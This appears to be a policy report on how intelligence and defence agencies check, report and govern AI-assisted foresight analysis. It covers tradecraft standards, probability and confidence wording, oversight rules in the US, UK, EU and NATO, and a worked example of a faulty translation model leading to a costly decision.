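The errors a second model catches also depend on what it compares the draft with. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would compare drafts with tradecraft standards, Government Executive reported. A check like that could find a judgement with no source or no statement of confidence, but it would miss a sentence that misreports its cited source unless the model also read that source.

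People may also become less careful once they know that a machine has checked the work, as the participants who saw AI-generated warnings in the Microsoft study may have done.

### Linking each claim to its passage

A platform can attach to each claim a link that opens the source at the relevant sentence. This cuts *c*, the time to check one claim. If *c* falls from four minutes to one in the earlier example, the tool saves 10 minutes instead of losing 140, even when 20% of its claims are wrong. No other remedy here has as large an effect on the time saved, and this one requires no change to the model.

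Links help only readers who open them. Citations can make a paragraph look as if somebody has checked it, and Deloitte's report for the Australian government, for example, had many references. A team could ask analysts to mark each link they open, so that a reviewer can see which claims someone has followed to the source. The platform could record this automatically, but opening a link doesn't prove that anyone read the passage.

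The whole paragraph is a better link target than a single sentence, because a reader who saw only the cod paper's sentence about small boats could easily miss the Danish failure two sentences later.

### Doing the analysis first without AI

An analyst who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer has something to compare it with. In both aircraft experiments, participants answered before seeing any advice, but some still switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much answering first helped.

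Doing the whole analysis first removes the time saved by using the tool. A quicker version is for the analyst to spend ten minutes writing down the expected answer and the evidence that would change it before opening the summary. An officer who had written "a cable might detect large ships, but I'd want to see a failed test" would be more likely to notice that the summary mentioned no failures. No published study has tested this quicker version in foresight.

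Full analysis without AI is still useful on a small scale. Each year, junior analysts could scan one subject by hand with an experienced colleague, and the team could then run the platform on the same collection. The juniors would get practice and mentoring, and the team would have an independent list of useful documents for counting what the platform missed.

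## How should findings from AI be reported to the people who decide?

A minister who receives an AI-assisted finding needs to know how strong the evidence is, what the AI did and what a person has checked. American intelligence agencies have had common rules on evidence and uncertainty since 2007, and rules on disclosing the use of AI since January 2025. The best evidence of how decision-makers react to AI-assisted findings comes from a British exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed the output of a fictional AI system. No public study appears to have followed a real AI-assisted foresight finding through to a decision.

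### The American standards

The US Congress demanded common standards for intelligence analysis in 2004, after a badly mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes (McMahon, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, 2024). The current standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ODNI has since amended. ODNI accused the last draft of *Global Trends* of breaking these standards.

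Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all the relevant information available. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. The four that matter most for AI output are describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, separating evidence from judgement, and considering alternatives.

Analysts who state how likely something is must use a fixed vocabulary.

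| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how well founded a judgement is, based on factors such as the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. It is separate from likelihood. An analyst who writes "high confidence" must not put a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

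### Does AI output meet the standards?

Suppose a platform answers a question about the invented cod paper with "Disused seabed cables detect small boats at night", and cites page 9. A reader can use the page number to find the source, but not to judge its quality. An analyst would have to add that the biologists posted the paper without peer review, that they are experts on fish and that an LLM translated it. The platform could supply some of this from stored records, but someone who knows the field has to judge how it affects the finding.

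The sentence also gives no likelihood, so a reader will take it as fact. And it doesn't separate the evidence, that one cable registered boats on three calm nights, from the judgement that such cables can detect boats in general.

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard, uses a surveillance report to show how an AI tool can replace evidence with a conclusion. A team sees a suspect drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside, but the tool reports only that the suspect drove "evasively". McMahon wants a tool to quote the original observations, label its interpretation and cite a source for what evasive driving looks like. It must also revise its conclusion if a later report shows that somebody else was driving.

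To meet the standard on alternatives, a tool must also offer a plausible rival explanation and explain why it is weaker. LLMs can generate rival explanations quickly. For the cod paper, a model might suggest that the cable picked up a harbour pump instead of engines. But LLMs may list explanations even when none is right, as in the BackTrend test, so someone who understands underwater sound should check the list.

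McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet these two standards, on judgement and alternatives. He chose them because a simple tool and a sample data set would be enough for a basic test, but he only recommends the experiment and reports no results. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* sets out a research question from an Air Force intelligence unit about how anyone can verify that an LLM is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. It notes that the same input can produce different outputs, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved like that. It also reports no results.

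A team could start by reporting measures such as the share of claims that the cited passages support and how often repeated runs reach the same judgement. Objectivity is harder to measure, because a model can give the same slanted answer every time.

McMahon also proposes new wording for Directive 203, which currently doesn't mention AI. Analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately exempts data that has only been processed by machine learning. That exemption would be a serious gap in foresight, where triage determines what analysts read. An analyst could explain every step of an argument and still not know about a paper that the software had filtered out.

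### Why a model's score isn't an analyst's confidence

A platform may attach a number such as 96% to a finding, which a hurried reader will probably take to mean "almost certain". In triage, the number may be a relevance score that is used to rank documents and has never been checked against outcomes. An LLM can also write that it is 96% sure, but it generates that figure the same way as the rest of its text, so it can be as overconfident as the models in the UK transport department's consultation tool.

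A team can check how accurate a model's scores are by comparing them with past results. If a model gave 200 findings a score of about 96% and 140 of them proved right, a finding it scores at 96% has about a 70% chance of being right.

Even an accurate score usually answers a narrower question than the minister's. Suppose the model is 96% sure that page 9 reports boats, and its scores are reliable. An analyst then estimates an 80% chance that the signals came from boats, if the page does report them. If they did, the analyst sees a 50% chance that an old cable in British waters would work too. The chance that all three are true is

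0.96 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.384.

If the case for British cables rests on this paper alone, the finding is therefore "unlikely", at about 38%.

The analyst's confidence depends on how much evidence lies behind that estimate. Suppose one cable has detected boats in 3 of 4 trials and another in 300 of 400. The best estimate of the detection rate is 75% for both, which counts as "likely". But the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 95% for the first cable, and only from about 71% to 79% for the second. One more failure would cut the first cable's estimate to 60% and hardly change the second's.

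Confidence levels confuse people even without AI. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, released in 2024, reports that agencies agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but not on the criteria for them. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers complained about statements that mixed confidence with likelihood, which led to the rule on putting the two in separate sentences, but the confusion continued. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the idea. A model's score adds another number that readers could confuse with likelihood or confidence.

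### What British officials said about trusting AI

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how to report AI-enriched intelligence, meaning findings derived partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study.

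The researchers reviewed published work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials had to decide what to do based on fictitious output from a machine-learning system that sorts items into categories.

The officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to corroborate the results. They thought AI findings could justify further investigation, but not high-stakes action on their own. One admitted knowing "so little about AI" that deciding felt impossible. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it.

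They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. This matters because foresight is largely about causes and consequences. An official might accept that a platform has found a new use for old cables but doubt its account of how that would affect naval strategy.

The exercise was small, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them. No comparison group received the same findings without any mention of AI, so the exercise can't show how much of the doubt was about AI. Officials have also had more than two years since then to get used to LLMs.

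Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- The office that sets British assessment standards should write guidance on the wording of AI caveats and on when a report must mention AI.
- Reports should stay readable for everyone, with technical details available on request.
- The Intelligence Assessment Academy should work out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic briefings on AI.
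- Short, optional expert briefings should come just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI findings.
- A formal programme should accredit AI systems, with each organisation testing them for its own uses.

Accreditation is probably the most useful, because a minister can't test a model. It would have to be repeated, though. The study cites research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from their training data.

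The briefings are less convincing. If they are optional, the officials who most need them may not go. The study also describes the training as a way to build decision-makers' trust, but it should teach them to doubt weak findings too. Its sponsors produce the intelligence that ministers would learn to trust, and Carter runs a company that specialises in teaming people with machines. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as AI becomes familiar, but familiarity can also lead to automation bias.

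They also suggest reducing a model's technical measurements to two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and combining them into one "statistical confidence" rating. The analyst would use that rating to choose the likelihood and confidence wording in the report. A single rating is easy to pass on, but it could hide large differences in performance between tasks, like those between the collections in the Newcastle health-scanning test.

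### When must a report mention AI?

Most people interviewed for the British study thought that a final report usually needs to say only that AI was used. For minor uses, such as corroborating a source, even that might be unnecessary. One worry was that describing a tool in detail could make readers give its findings too much weight.

In December 2024, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a standard on citing open-source and commercial information, which also covers how to cite AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive issued in January, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit this notice to protect operations, sources and methods, or security. Staff remain accountable for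 analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject what it suggests. Where relevant, agencies must also design AI so that staff can meet Directive 203.

The labelling rule doesn't specify whether triage counts as substantial influence. A watermark works for an LLM-written summary but not for a document that triage left out. The AI directive also exempts unmodified free tools that staff use lawfully on the same terms as the public. An analyst's use of a free chatbot might therefore need a citation but no label.

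In June 2026 President Trump replaced the national security memorandum that the AI directive takes its risk rules from (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). The labelling rule doesn't refer to that memorandum, so it may be unaffected.

An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief argued in May 2026 that the AI directive only partly closes the gap, and that tradecraft standards should cover the data an AI tool used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. These details would help a reviewer repeat the work, but few ministers would want them on the front page of a report.

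### One finding, rewritten

Suppose a draft briefing contains this sentence: "AI analysis shows with 96% confidence that old seabed cables can detect small boats." A version that follows the American standards might read:

> A disused telephone cable in British waters is unlikely to detect small boats. We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies on one Norwegian paper that has not been peer reviewed. The paper reports that a cable registered boats within 200 metres on three calm nights but none in stronger winds. A Danish group's cable detected no boats. A successful trial in rough weather would change our view. An AI system chose the paper from 40,000 documents and translated it, and an analyst who reads Norwegian checked the translation of page 9 against the original. The system may have missed other relevant papers.

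The first paragraph separates the likelihood from the confidence and the evidence from the judgement. The second shows the minister which steps to question. With only a label such as "AI-assisted", the minister would not know whether the software had corrected the spelling or chosen the evidence.

Following the British advice on layers, an annex could give the model's name and version, the search date, and the 96% score with a note on what it measures. It could also give the number of rejected documents an analyst sampled and the number of relevant papers the system could still have missed.

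### How much of the assessment should AI do?

The right wording also depends on how much of the work a government gives to AI. In *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld think the most prudent role for generative AI is as a "co-pilot" that would free busy analysts to apply their expertise, tacit knowledge and "sense of reality". Dylan and Grossfeld study intelligence at King's College London, so they have less to gain from AI sales than a supplier does, though they may be inclined to value the human craft they study.

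This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for a report. But, as Pfaff warned, an assistant that drafts early can shape the analyst's view. McMahon cites studies in which many knowledge workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. If an analyst signs a key judgement that a machine drafted, as the CIA's planned AI coworkers might allow, a reader can't tell how much thought the analyst gave it. The arrangement is stronger when AI searches and translates and the analyst writes the judgement first. It may not last, though. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, predicts that AI will first take over routine tasks and eventually apply tradecraft itself to answer policymakers' questions.

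The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has also proposed with CETaS that analysts use several models at once. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) want analysts to compare model outputs as data points, not treat them as finished intelligence. In early 2025 they found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, because such events are rare, the data is patchy and individual leaders can act on impulse. They recommend that the American and British governments fund an expensive three-phase project, which would presumably benefit institutes like theirs. The project would start with shared data, move on to a set of models and end with a simulation run thousands of times to show how conflict might break out.

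As with majority voting, comparing models helps less when they share errors. If each of *n* models has a typical error of *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If five models are each typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically off by about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is off by about 8.2 points. High correlation is plausible here because models of rare events have to learn from the same few wars and coups.

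An average can also hide an important disagreement. If four models put the chance of a coup at 20% to 35% and a fifth puts it at 70%, the minister should see the range and the analyst's explanation of the outlier. The planned simulation makes disagreement harder to see, since thousands of runs of one model can agree closely while sharing a bad assumption.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the finished report with a continuous, structured record of reasoning. Analysts would log each judgement as they made it, including how reliable they thought a source was and how much weight they gave it. Customers would query the latest judgements through a chat system and could trace each one to its basis. Its unnamed writers are building such a programme, so they have an interest in its success, but they admit they have no long track record.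 They would leave judgement to people, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached a conclusion.

A permanent record would make it possible to score judgements later. The paper suggests the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an analyst gives ten events an 80% chance and eight happen, the score is

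(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The paper goes too far in claiming that accuracy would become measurable for the first time, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments already used such scores. A judgement about 2055 can't be scored until 2055, but a foresight team could score forecasts about earlier signposts, such as whether any navy will announce a cable trial by 2029.

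If findings were delivered by chat, the system would write a new version of the record for each customer after the analysts had finished checking. Two ministers could then arrive at the same meeting with different versions of one assessment, neither of which an analyst had read. The official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war stressed collective decisions and a shared understanding of how solid the evidence was, as Hughes and colleagues recall. A government could keep the record for analysts and reviewers and still give everyone in the meeting the same short report. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) acknowledge in *Emergent Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal, that their ideas for AI-era intelligence rely heavily on substantial advances in AI.

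In September 2026 the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, proposed AI-run strategic intelligence and simulation at the centre of government. Under the slogan "automate intelligence to elevate judgment", machines would show leaders their options and the probable consequences of policies, and people would make the decisions, according to The National. The newspaper doesn't say who funds the institute, which readers would want to know when weighing its advice.

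Simulating a policy means predicting its effects, the task for which officials in the British exercise trusted AI least. The slogan is also wrong to separate intelligence from judgement, because choosing which documents count and how much to trust them requires judgement. If a machine makes those choices, it narrows the options before the leader sees them.

A leader's own office might choose the questions, the sources and the policies to simulate. American analysts who think that politics has distorted a judgement can complain within their agency and then to the independent analytic ombuds at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An automated system would have no analysts to notice such distortion, so someone outside the leader's office would need access to its logs.

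## Which rules apply, and who answers for a mistake?

American law requires intelligence agencies to evaluate their AI tools, but President Trump withdrew the detailed safety rules of 2024, and no replacement appears to be public. British, European and NATO rules mostly exclude security work, set no special duties for tools that only sort documents, or leave the checking to the organisations that use them. When an AI-assisted assessment is wrong, American intelligence staff answer for it, even if the error began with a supplier. This section relies on published rules and reporting on them, so it cannot show whether agencies follow those rules on classified networks.

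| Rules | Who tests a tool before use | Who hears about errors | What outsiders can see | Is document sifting high risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | The agency itself | The agency's AI chief and oversight offices | Very little | Probably not, if a person writes the assessment |
| UK Ministry of Defence | The ministry, with its suppliers | Officials inside the ministry | The policy, but not test results | The ministry decides case by case |
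| EU AI Act | Usually the supplier, for high-risk systems | National regulators, for serious incidents | A public register, with gaps for policing and migration | No, and security use is outside the Act |
| NATO | Not published | Not published | The principles | No published category |

### The United States

The White House budget office's AI guidance for civilian agencies doesn't cover national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. In October 2024 the Biden administration covered AI in those systems with a national security memorandum and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

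Under the framework, agencies had to treat AI as high impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, for example to national security or civil rights. They also had to presume that using AI as the "sole means" of producing and distributing finished intelligence was high impact. Before using a tool in either way, an agency had to test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and take steps against automation bias. Where practicable, someone who hadn't worked on the tool had to evaluate it. Agencies also had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly list of high-impact uses.

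These duties probably wouldn't have applied to a document-sifting platform. If software picks 30 papers out of 40,000 and an analyst writes an assessment from them, AI isn't the sole means of producing it, even though nobody has seen the other 39,970 papers. Each agency could decide for itself whether the selection was a principal basis for a later decision. For uses below the high-impact threshold, the framework only encouraged agencies to take the same precautions.

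On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. Officials had until 3 September to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review. As of early December, the new policy does not appear to be public, and it may be late or classified.

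A section of the U.S. Code on AI in the intelligence agencies still applies, since a president can withdraw a memorandum but not a statute. It requires the director of national intelligence to set minimum guidelines for monitoring and auditing models, retiring those that perform poorly and documenting what suppliers deliver. The agencies' AI chief must set testing standards in proportion to risk. The law's examples of common uses to test include machine translation and object recognition, but not triage or summarising.

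Congress added to these duties in December 2025, and each agency head must now track and evaluate the performance of AI that the agency buys or builds, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. The evaluation must cover efficacy, fairness, lawfulness and several other qualities, but the section sets no pass mark and doesn't require agencies to publish results. The main intelligence agencies must also brief Congress by 18 December 2026 on common measures of how well they are adopting new technology, according to Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* (2025), a summary by a government software reseller. Those measures cover adoption, integration and operational impact, so an agency could score well on them with a tool that nobody has tested for missed documents.

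A team under the Pentagon's AI chief must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). A foresight team's reading tool may be too small to count as major.

The intelligence agencies also have their own directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which goes further than the requirement to label AI output. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, list each model in a shared registry, keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable, and have a process for dealing with inaccurate results. But each agency audits itself, and only its own staff need to be able to check the results. The directive takes its minimum safeguards from the 2024 framework. ODNI kept the directive, with technical amendments, after Trump took office, but doesn't appear to have said publicly how much of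 it still applies after the June memorandum.

Under December 2025 budget office guidance on buying LLMs, a supplier that builds its product on another company's model may have to disclose the filters and hidden instructions it adds, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Those disclosures would help a foresight team find out why a platform kept giving one subject low scores. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, though the budget office encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

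### Britain, the European Union and NATO

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, including what each tool does, who is responsible for it and what its risks are. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A horizon-scanning pipeline normally does neither, so it would probably be out of scope even in a civilian department. If a defence tool is in scope, officials can withhold information on national security grounds.

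The Ministry of Defence published its own AI policy in 2022, with five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned these into duties for the ministry's staff. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life. The directive covers AI across defence, so it should apply to document platforms as well as drones. The ministry doesn't have to publish the assessments, and none for a foresight platform appears to be public.

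The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private firm runs them. A firm that sells the same platform to a defence ministry and to banks must still make the product comply with the Act, but the ministry's security use is exempt. The Act does little for a civilian foresight office, because its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts, but not scanning journals for early signs of change. Suppliers of foresight platforms therefore don't have to build in automatic logging or report serious incidents to regulators, as suppliers of high-risk systems must, unless a customer writes those duties into the contract.

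NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its Data and AI Review Board oversees responsible use across the alliance and helps carry out NATO's revised AI strategy, which calls for rigorous testing. Allied Command Transformation co-chairs the board with NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, hybrid and cyber. The command also led the work on FELIX and AIDA, so one of the two chairs comes from the organisation whose document tools the board would have to judge. No review of either tool by the board appears to be public.

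### One error, from supplier to minister

To see how these rules would work in practice, suppose a ministry's foresight team licenses a platform that translates foreign papers and answers questions about them. On 3 March the supplier replaces the translation model without telling its customers, and the new model sometimes drops a negative. Page 9 of the cod paper reports that the cable registered no boats in stronger winds, but in the new English version it registered them.

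Suppose an analyst asks the platform about old cables. It answers that the cables can detect small boats even in strong winds, and it links to page 9 of a source. The analyst opens the link and finds that the English text supports the claim. A reviewer confirms that the draft cites a source and gives a likelihood. The minister reads the assessment and spends £20 million on a trial of old cables instead of on new sensors, but the cables detect nothing in the first autumn storm.

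| Who | What went wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Released a model that drops negatives | Version number, release date and the supplier's own test results |
| Agency | Didn't retest the platform after the change | Notices of changes, and test results for each version |
| Analyst | Checked the claim against the translation, not the Norwegian | The original page, the translation on screen and the links opened |
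| Reviewer | Checked that there was a citation, not what the source said | The reviewer's notes |
| Minister | Didn't know that the claim rested on a machine translation | The briefing as delivered |

An investigator would start with the claim in the briefing and work backwards. The most useful record is the translation that the analyst saw. If the platform stores only the Norwegian paper and translates it each time someone opens it, a later translation may correct the mistake, making it look as if the analyst misread the page.

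If the log also records the model's version, the investigator can run page 9 through the old and new models and compare the results. This works only if the supplier has kept both, so the contract needs to require the supplier to announce each change, keep old versions for a fixed period (perhaps two years), and let the agency's investigators test them.

Good logs also make it easier to repair the damage. Suppose the platform handled 1.8 million documents between March and the storm, and the faulty model translated 9,000 of them. With version records, the team can retranslate those 9,000 and look for sentences whose meaning has changed. Otherwise, any of the 1.8 million could be affected. At two kilobytes an entry, the full log would take up 3.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

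The Pentagon already requires similar records for software development. Since 8 September 2026, teams using AI to write its software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and the AI services they use must let designated authorities audit that use. These rules don't cover intelligence analysis, but recording a translation model's version is as important for an assessment as recording a coding model's version is for software.

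A clause in Trump's June memorandum could also have helped. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause appears beside a ban on suppliers disabling such systems, but the silent update of 3 March would also breach it if a foresight platform counts as a system that a mission depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). But notice alone wouldn't have caught the error, because an agency that approved the new model without testing it would have received the same translation.

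### Who answers for it?

In the United States, the analyst would carry much of the responsibility, because the intelligence directive keeps staff accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. That is fair if the analyst could have found the mistake. In this case the analyst did open the source, but only a colleague who reads Norwegian would have noticed anything wrong.

The rules for people higher up focus on other harms. The June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting civil liberties. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an article by National Security Agency staff in the agency's research magazine, The Next Wave, says that owners of national security systems must make sure any model they adopt protects privacy and civil liberties, whoever built it. A false sentence about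 cables and boats violates nobody's rights, so an agency could meet all of these obligations and still mislead the minister.

Whether the supplier pays depends on what it promised. Suppose the contract includes a test set of 1,000 Norwegian sentences containing a negative and requires the model to preserve the negative in at least 990. If a new model does so in only 960, the agency has a clear claim. If the contract promises only that the service will be available 99.9% of the time, the same result doesn't breach it. The director of national intelligence must by law specify how agencies should develop such performance objectives and enforce them against suppliers. Congress also ordered model contract terms on subjects such as data rights and avoiding dependence on proprietary products, but agencies don't have to use them.

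The minister would answer to parliament for spending the money, but could reasonably say that nothing in the assessment indicated that machine translation had been used. The chief constable of West Midlands Police was in a similar position when he wrongly told MPs where an invented football match had come from.

### Who can demand the records?

In the United States, inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can examine an agency's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. The congressional intelligence committees can summon officials and demand documents, mostly in private. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has long had more trouble getting information from intelligence agencies than from other departments.

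Congress may strengthen this oversight. The House intelligence committee's bill for 2027 would give new powers to the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies and create a chief AI officer for them, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reported in May, includes a title on AI. Neither bill had become law by July.

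In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament can require information from the intelligence agencies, though ministers can veto some disclosures. The National Audit Office has a legal right to see the documents behind a department's spending, so it could ask for the platform's contract and test results after the £20 million trial failed. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees interception and other intrusive methods of collection, but would probably have no reason to look into the cod paper, which was on a public website. The EU's AI regulators would have no authority over a defence ministry's platform. At NATO, member governments can ask questions, and the alliance's board of auditors examines how its bodies spend money.

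These bodies can obtain a record only if somebody kept it, and they need a reason to ask for it. The failed cable trial would prompt questions, but if the platform had left the cod paper out of the reading list, no trial would have happened and nobody would have complained. Inquiries therefore can't replace routine checks of what a platform rejects.

### Speed, secrecy and independent testing

The June memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors pressed ahead. Collins reported in September 2026 that John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, had promised to take "smart risks", experiment and correct course along the way. Delay is a strong argument against slow tests but a weak one against quick tests. If a supplier releases a new model every 120 days and an agency takes 90 days to test each one, its analysts have the latest model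 only a quarter of the time. If the test takes a week, they have it 94% of the time.

Critics worry most about who can waive the safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. Its chief AI officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons, and can't waive the law or government-wide policy.

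In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and never expires. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, also considered the waiver power a large loophole. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the June memorandum of paying only lip service to constitutional rights.

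The 2024 framework also allowed waivers, but with tighter limits. Agencies could waive the minimum safeguards but not the bans on certain uses, and each waiver lapsed after a year unless the chief AI officer renewed it. Agencies had to publish how many waivers were active. The framework's standard for independent evaluation was fairly weak, because the evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer, whose job also included promoting AI and granting the waivers.

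Agencies also have good reasons for some secrecy. If Dstl published its list of more than 200 key phrases, a foreign laboratory could avoid them in its papers. If an agency published recall figures by language, an adversary would learn which languages its platform handles worst. But independent testers with security clearances could examine a platform on the classified network and report in full to an inspector general or a parliamentary committee, without publishing such details. The public could still learn that the test took place, who did it and whether the agency acted on it.

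Both objections carry less weight in foresight than in cyber defence. A study that looks ahead to 2055 can wait a week for a test, and defence ministries publish many of their foresight reports anyway. The White House accord with AI companies of 29 September 2026 commits six firms to internal safety teams and outside auditors, Reuters reported, but none of its reported terms covers how an agency tests, logs or corrects its own use of a model.

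A small test can be useful. The faulty translation model dropped 40 negatives in 1,000, or 4%. If the ministry had tested each new version on 200 Norwegian sentences containing a negative, the chance of the faulty one keeping all 200 negatives would have been 0.96²⁰⁰, or less than one in 3,000. Someone who reads Norwegian could have checked the results in an afternoon.
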